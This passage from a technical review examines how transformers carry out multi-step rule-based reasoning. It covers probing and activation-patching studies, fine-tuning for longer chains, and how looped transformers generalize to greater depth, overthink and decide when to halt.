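The last layers sometimes made the answer less readable. In Phi-4-Reasoning, probe accuracy on 10-step stories peaked at 50% in the middle of the network and fell to 10% at the end, so the model has no saturation layer under the definition above. Curth and colleagues think the prompt format may be partly responsible.

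They also used activation patching to find the layers in which the model combines the relations. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", then copied a single hidden state from the original run into the changed one and measured how far the original prediction returned:

recovery = (d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed),

where d is the output score of the original answer minus that of the new one, and negative values count as 0. Early in the network, copying the state of the changed word restores the prediction, because its information hasn't yet moved elsewhere. Late in the network, copying the state of the last token does so, because the information has arrived. In the layers between, neither works well, and this is where the model combines information from different tokens.

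In the existing models, information generally left the changed word earlier in longer stories. It also tended to reach the last token earlier when the stories contained only siblings, but not when the relations were more varied.

### Fine-tuning for longer stories

Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to the attention layers, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

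| Result | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer becomes readable later for longer stories | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Combines relations over more layers for longer stories | Yes | Yes, and over more layers in total |
| Stories of 11 to 15 steps after training on 2 to 10 | No loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| General language ability | Mostly kept | Lost |

In the LoRA models, the answer becomes readable to a probe at about the same layer whatever the length of the story. But patching shows that the model starts combining relations earlier and finishes later when the chain is longer. An answer probe alone can therefore miss differences in how many layers a problem takes.

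The patching results come from at most 30 stories per setting, but they are based on interventions, not just on what a probe can decode. They differ from the calculation study, in which models started later on longer problems. Models seem able to complete a longer chain by starting sooner, at least when the story gives the relations in order and the model can combine them before it reaches the question.

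### Length, rule count and format

Probes may saturate at a later layer on deeper proofs because of the size of the input rather than the extra steps. Deeper problems usually have more sentences, so the network may need more layers just to find the relevant ones, and a probe that seems to detect depth may be detecting input length or the number of rules. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy after layer 32 of a language model, but differences in task format explained all of it, and causal tests found no link to how the model reasoned. More powerful probes don't solve the problem because, as Vompa and Tammet point out, a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm, even one that the network can't carry out. A convincing test would take pairs of theories with the same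 length and number of rules, swap the hidden states for one intermediate conclusion between them, and check whether the answer changes.

### Probes beyond the training depth limit

No published study appears to probe a transformer layer by layer on rule-based proofs deeper than those it trained on. The settling curves stop at depth 6, the attention probe stops at depth 1, and the RoBERTa probes don't separate depths. The three predictions for a twelve-step proof are therefore still untested in this form.

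The closest evidence comes from Curth and colleagues, who trained their models on 2 to 10 steps and tested them on 11 to 15. They suggest that fully fine-tuned models failed on the longer stories because they had learned to spread the work for the training lengths over all their layers, leaving "no capacity in reserve". This would be a version of the learned schedule with no spare layers. Their explanation is a conjecture, and changing every weight on just 1,000 stories could also have harmed generalization in other ways.

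The LoRA models' success is also hard to interpret. The family trees have only three generations, so longer stories must contain a larger share of sibling relations. Adding a sibling usually doesn't change the answer. For example, if Juan is Kenneth's grandson, so is Juan's brother. A 15-step story may therefore require far fewer than 15 real inferences.

Accuracy results are mixed on whether networks stop with layers still unused. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers handled more steps within their training range than a four-layer one, but still failed to generalize to more complex problems. By contrast, Vompa and Tammet's 128-layer network did well at depths 7 to 12. The two studies differ in whether the facts are in the weights or in the input, and in whether training included the steps.

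A probe may also fail on deeper problems because of how it was trained. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) trained a linear probe to read the length of a list from a language model's hidden states, using lists of 3 to 10 items. On lists of 11 to 15 items, the probe's average estimate stayed near 9.9, and no estimate rounded to the correct length at any layer. Yet when probes were trained on every length except one, they identified the missing length more than 70% of the time for lengths 11 to 14. The hidden states therefore did contain information about the longer lists, but the first probe had not learned to read it.

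A probe for completed steps could fail in this way. If it was trained only on problems up to depth 6, its readings might level off at six on a twelve-step proof even though the network had gone further, and the result would look just like a learned schedule. The probe therefore needs to be trained on deeper problems, including depths the network never trained on.

Vompa and Tammet's read-out has less of this problem because it doesn't learn a scale of depths. They already have networks of 8 to 128 layers and test problems up to depth 12. Applying the read-out to the intermediate conclusions of those problems would show whether the readable facts stop at the sixth step, continue until the layers run out, or skip ahead. But the rotations come from problems of depth 6 or less, so they would first have to be checked against the hidden states of deeper ones.

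## Transformers that repeat the same layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can reuse what the block has learned on every pass. This could remove the limit on circuits whose steps are tied to particular layers. The operation that derives the third fact in a chain could also derive the fourth if the network runs another pass.

### One block, many passes

If f stands for the block and h⁽ʳ⁾ for the hidden states after r passes, the network computes

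h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾).

A four-layer block run eight times does as much computation as a 32-layer network, with an eighth of the layer weights. Researchers can fix the number of passes, draw it at random for each batch of training examples, or train the network to determine when to stop. They can also run more passes after training without changing any weights.

If the block has learned to do one round of forward-chaining per pass, it proves "Nora is big" on the third pass. If it keeps doing this on later passes, a model trained on three-step proofs could solve a twelve-step proof in twelve passes.

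Training for three passes doesn't guarantee this, because it only rewards the right answer after the third. To go further, the block has to record "Nora is smart" in a form that it can read as a condition on the next pass. ProofWriter's iterated method does this easily because it writes each new fact as an English sentence, but a looped transformer passes on only vectors. The block also has to leave a finished proof unchanged. Forward-chaining without negation suits this requirement, because further rounds add nothing once every fact that follows from the rules has been derived. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives an example of a task without such an endpoint, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that must keep changing at every step.

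### Longer chains of memorized facts

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* is the most detailed study of extra passes on multi-step questions. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. The study's own data is artificial, with 200 entities, ten relations and 2,000 facts. Each question gives one entity and a list of relations, and the model must directly output the entity at the end of the chain.

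The model has to retrieve the facts from its weights, whereas a RuleTaker model gets new facts and rules in every input. The questions are easier in one respect, because they list the relations in order, while a RuleTaker model has to select which rules to use.

The looped models repeat a block of four layers. With a single pass, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it learned chains of only two or three steps. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers match the computation of two, four and six passes. They did worse than looped models of the same total depth, even within their training range, and none solved chains longer than that range.

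Each model trained in stages, starting with single facts and two-step chains. Once it answered 95% of new two-step questions correctly, it moved on to three-step chains, and it continued this way until it failed a stage. Progress was very uneven. One model took over 1.3 million training updates to master chains of up to four steps, but very few more to reach 19 steps. The researchers conclude that the hard part is discovering how to combine facts at all.

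All the models did poorly on longer chains when they ran for the same number of passes as in training. Extra passes helped only the models trained with more than four. The table shows the chain lengths some of them reached.

| Passes in training | Longest chain in training | Longest chain solved with extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Varied, 2 to 8 | 12 | 19 |

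In a related analysis, the researchers counted a length as solved at 60% accuracy, so "solved" doesn't mean near-perfect. Guessing among 200 entities would score 0.5%.

The models in the last three rows all trained on the same chains, so the difference between 14 and 19 steps comes from how many passes they used in training. Varying the number of passes didn't extend the range any further than always using eight, but it helped a model get through more stages, learn from longer chains and then solve longer ones still. Neither a larger block nor a higher maximum number of passes consistently improved the ratio of the longest chain solved to the longest one learned.

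*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) also found that using more than about two passes in training didn't improve accuracy on problems like those in training, but accuracy on problems from outside the training distribution kept improving up to about 36 passes. A researcher who tested only on familiar problems would therefore choose far too few passes for unfamiliar ones.

The starting weights mattered too. The main models in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* began with a block that left its input unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, five runs of the same five-pass model varied widely. One gained nothing from extra passes, another improved and did not later decline, and the other three improved by varying amounts but got worse when run for too long.

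### An 80-step result that was a shortcut

An earlier version of the experiment seemed far more successful, with models trained on chains of up to 40 steps doing well even at 80. To find out how, the researchers replaced the hidden states of a 60-step question one at a time with those from another question. Replacements near the end of the list of relations changed the answer most, so the model was largely ignoring the earlier relations.

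The last few relations nearly determined the answer. This can happen when relations link several entities to the same one. For example, if many people have the same employer and many employers are in the same city, almost every starting point leads to the same place after enough steps. The researchers rebuilt the data so that each relation links different entities to different entities. The same list of relations then never leads from two starting points to the same answer, so the model has to follow the whole list. The results in the table come from the rebuilt data.

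### Facts stored in the wrong layers

The same study used a simpler experiment to examine why ordinary transformers fail to combine facts. The researchers left 5% of the 40,000 facts out of all two-step training examples, so the models learned these facts individually but never as part of a chain. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely on two-step questions built from them. A looped model with two passes learned to answer such questions after about 7,000 rounds of training, and one with four passes took about 2,000.

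The researchers used the logit lens to see what went wrong. In an ordinary eight-layer network, the linking entity (John Lennon in the example) became readable only from about layer 7 for held-out facts. That left too few layers for the second look-up, and training had also done little to make the later layers store those facts. In the looped model, the second pass used the same weights as the first, so any fact available for one step was available for the other.

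Activation patching supported this account. The researchers altered the first part of a question, then restored the original hidden state at the first relation. Restoring it at any layer of the looped model's first pass helped recover the right answer. But these analyses cover only two-step questions, so they don't show what happens inside a model that solves a 24-step chain.

The two-step problem can also be fixed without sharing weights. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2 on the same kind of task and changed only the training data. They presented each fact a second time, adding a placeholder token so that its relation appeared in the position of the second relation in a two-step question. Accuracy on chains of held-out facts rose from near zero to perfect.

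The new format worked only under certain conditions. It failed when Venuto and Venuto applied it only to the held-out facts or when they removed the two-step training examples, and it had a partial effect when they applied it to only some of the held-out facts. They suggest that the shared format lets the network process held-out facts like the ones it has learned to combine.

The failure on two-step questions is therefore not an inherent limit of ordinary transformers. The method may not extend to longer chains, though, which Venuto and Venuto didn't test. It trains the network to retrieve a fact in a particular position, and a longer chain might need similar training for each further step. A longer chain might also need more layers than the network has, and the method can't add them.

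### When extra passes spoil the answer

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* found that extra passes eventually made the answers less certain, an effect known as *overthinking*. The right entity's lead in score over its strongest competitor grew up to a certain pass and then shrank, for short chains as well as long ones. Longer chains had a smaller lead at their best, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. The decline was much slower in models trained with a varying number of passes, but running them for more than 15 passes did not improve results further on unfamiliar depths.

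*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. The model receives an undirected graph and must decide which points are connected, which is like applying one-condition rules that hold in both directions. The model is a simplified attention block without softmax or an MLP, and each pass through it triples the distance over which it spreads information.

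The trained block has a small flaw. Besides spreading information along the edges, it pulls the result slightly towards a uniform matrix in which every pair of points looks connected. Let c(t) be the strength of the part that still depends on the graph after t passes. For a block trained with K passes,

c(t) = c(K)^[(3ᵗ − 1)/(3ᴷ − 1)], with c(K) = κ/(κ + δ).

Here δ measures the error remaining after K passes on the training graphs, and κ is the average number of separate components beyond the first. If some training graphs are too large to finish in K passes, δ is above zero and c(K) is below one, because weakening an unfinished result reduces the average error.

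At the training depth this hardly matters, but the exponent grows very quickly. If K = 3 and c(3) = 0.95, then c(4) is 0.85, c(5) is 0.62, c(6) is 0.24 and c(7) is 0.01. After seven passes, connected and unconnected points are almost indistinguishable, and the model starts to predict false connections.

The number of passes therefore has to fall within a window. In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a block with three passes on chains of four points. On chains of 16 points, it classified every pair correctly after six passes but made mistakes after fewer or more. Training with more passes reduces the error δ and widens the window, although it can slow training. Their proof covers only this simplified block, so it doesn't establish that overthinking has the same cause in full transformers.

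Several designs try to keep the state stable. One feeds the original input back into the block at every pass. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) tested this with different ways of rescaling the output on chess, sudoku and running sums, and found that the combination affected accuracy on harder problems. But feeding the input back in did not prevent overthinking in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. Another design, from *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), lets the model draw on the outputs of earlier passes instead of only the last one, so one bad pass doesn't necessarily overwrite the earlier results.

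### Rules given in the input

Vompa and Tammet ran the closest test on rule-based proofs. They replaced their network's eight separate layers with a single layer run eight times, and trained the network on rule-first problems up to depth 6 with all three training aids. The table shows the percentage of correct direct answers for versions with MLPs, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Label-first, depth 0–6 | Label-first, depth 7–12 | Rule-first, depth 0–6 | Rule-first, depth 7–12 |
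|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate layers | 89.1 | 63.4 | 99.2 | 73.4 |
| One layer, eight passes | 95.9 | 63.4 | 99.9 | 76.5 |

Repeating one layer uses far fewer weights and raises accuracy on label-first problems by 6.8 points within the training depth limit. Beyond the limit, it makes no difference on label-first problems, and the gain of 3.1 points on rule-first problems is within the variation between runs. On larger label-first problems, with up to 60 attributes, the network that repeats one layer is slightly less accurate at depths 7 to 12 (53.5% compared with 56.2%).

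The MLP seems to matter more when the weights are shared. Without it, the looped network scores only 0.8 points higher than the ordinary one on label-first problems up to depth 6. This may be because a repeated layer has to check the rules' conditions on every pass, which the MLPs do in the hand-built BERT.

These results don't show whether extra passes help with deeper proofs, because Vompa and Tammet report no run of more than eight passes. If a network did one round of forward-chaining per pass, solved every problem at depths 7 and 8, and guessed at the other four depths, it would score about 67%, close to the observed 63.4%. The average doesn't show whether the network did this or did moderately badly at every depth. The obvious next test is to run the same trained network for 12 or 16 passes.

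Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, ran extra passes through the same layers on problems given in the input, though not on rules with several conditions. In one task, the model decides whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another. It trained on paths of up to five steps with five to eight passes, and solved paths of eight steps when given at least eight passes. With one pass fewer than the path required, it did no better than guessing. An ordinary transformer with about four times as many weights scored 77% at six steps and did no better than guessing by eight steps.

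This task is easier than reading rules because an attention mask lets each point attend only to its neighbours. The mask builds the graph into the attention, and information can move exactly one step per pass. Even so, the looped model dropped to 50% at ten steps, however many passes it ran. A model twice as wide scored 84% at ten steps, so the width of the hidden state also limited how many steps the model could handle.

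The model also has a gate that sets how much of the old state to keep at each pass. At the start of training, the gate keeps about 88% of it. In the graph task, running the model for up to 20 passes rarely made an answer it had already found worse. Models without the gate were about as accurate on average, but their accuracy varied much more from run to run.

When Chen removed the mask and used sentences instead, most of the advantage disappeared. The model read shuffled statements about family relations, some of them irrelevant, and had to check a claimed relation. After training on chains of two to five steps, it scored at least 66% at six and seven steps with enough passes, but its accuracy was close to chance by nine. An ordinary transformer with over four times as many weights was at least as accurate on the longer chains, so looping reduced the number of weights but did not extend the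 depth the model could handle.

The training target for intermediate passes can also matter. In the graph task, Chen tried rewarding the wider model for the right final answer after every pass, not just the last. Accuracy at ten steps fell from 84% to about 50%. After one pass, the model now scored 65% to 69% on twelve-step paths, although the mask limited it to information from one step away. It must have been guessing from other properties of the graph, which the training rewarded by requiring an answer before the network could have worked it out. This doesn't contradict the benefit of joint training for Vompa and Tammet, whose model learned to write out the intermediate facts and so was rewarded for steps of the proof.

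### High scores on ProofWriter and RuleTaker

*Think Deep, Speak Once* (Panwar, Singh and Bansal, 2026) applies looping to the two original datasets with a system called ReLIT. TinyLlama, a frozen language model with 1.1 billion parameters, processes the problem once. A small trainable block then repeatedly updates a working memory and a current answer, using TinyLlama's output each time. A separate output is trained to predict whether the current answer is already right, and the system halts when the predicted probability is above one half. Each halting step includes several passes through the block.

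The system trained on 5,000 examples from each dataset and correctly answered 98.6% of ProofWriter questions and 97.6% of RuleTaker questions. It halted after an average of 3.6 steps on ProofWriter and 5.2 on RuleTaker. The accuracy is high for so little training data, but Panwar and colleagues don't break it down by proof depth or keep deeper proofs out of training, so they don't test unseen depths. They also don't compare the system with the same block run only once, so we can't tell how much the repetition contributes.

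### What the halting step measures

Panwar and colleagues conclude from the higher average halting step on RuleTaker that the system computes for longer on harder rules. But they chose a different number of training steps for each dataset, and the average halting step rises with that number. HELP and NaN-NLI, in the table below, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and don't involve chains of given rules.

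| Dataset | Steps set for training | Average halting step | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3 | 3.6 | 98.6 |
| RuleTaker | 6 | 5.2 | 97.6 |
| HELP | 8 | 6.8 | 53.4 |
| NaN-NLI | 16 | 7.8 | 55.2 |

The system runs longest on NaN-NLI, where it had only 200 training examples. The RuleTaker version also uses a four-layer block, compared with one layer for ProofWriter. So the averages could reflect the settings, the amount of training data or the model's uncertainty as much as proof depth. In one RuleTaker example, the query "Bob is kind" repeats a stated fact, so its depth is 0, but the answer still switches from No to Yes, back to No and to Yes again before it settles.

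In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, the model halts when its answer is fairly certain and has almost stopped changing from one pass to the next. It makes more passes for chains with more steps. But each step also adds one relation to the question, so depth and input length increase together, and the number of passes could depend on either.

Chen tested a network that learns when to halt through *adaptive computation time*. The network produces a halting probability at each pass and stops once these probabilities add up to a threshold. Training also penalizes extra passes. The average number of passes rose only from about 3 for one-step paths to about 4.5 for paths of 8 to 12 steps, and the network was guessing from eight steps onwards. It had learned a number of passes that suited its training problems and barely increased it for deeper ones. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes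 that many later looped models drop this mechanism, and that the designers of an alternative called it "notably unstable".

The pass at which an answer settles doesn't depend on depth alone, even when the number of passes is fixed, as the difference between the two samplers showed for Vompa and Tammet's looped network. One could separate depth from the size of the theory by asking several queries about the same theory, such as "Nora is rough" (depth 1) and "Nora is big" (depth 3), and then adding irrelevant rules while keeping the depth the same.

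Unprovable queries complicate the comparison. A forward-chaining model can stop as soon as it proves that Nora is big, but to reject "Omar is big" it has to continue until a round adds no new facts. The number of passes it needs for an unprovable query therefore depends on the whole theory.

The usual halting test, whether the answer has stopped changing, is also risky for true-or-false questions. Under the closed-world assumption, a forward-chaining model might answer False to "Nora is big" after the first and second passes because the proof isn't complete until the third. The test would stop the model after the second pass, before the answer changes to True. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, halting on stability alone often stopped the model too early, so the researchers also required it to be fairly certain. That extra requirement may not be enough if the model is confident in False until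 it finds a proof. A safer rule for forward-chaining would be to stop only when no fact in the theory has changed, since "Nora is smart" becomes true on the second pass even though the answer stays the same.
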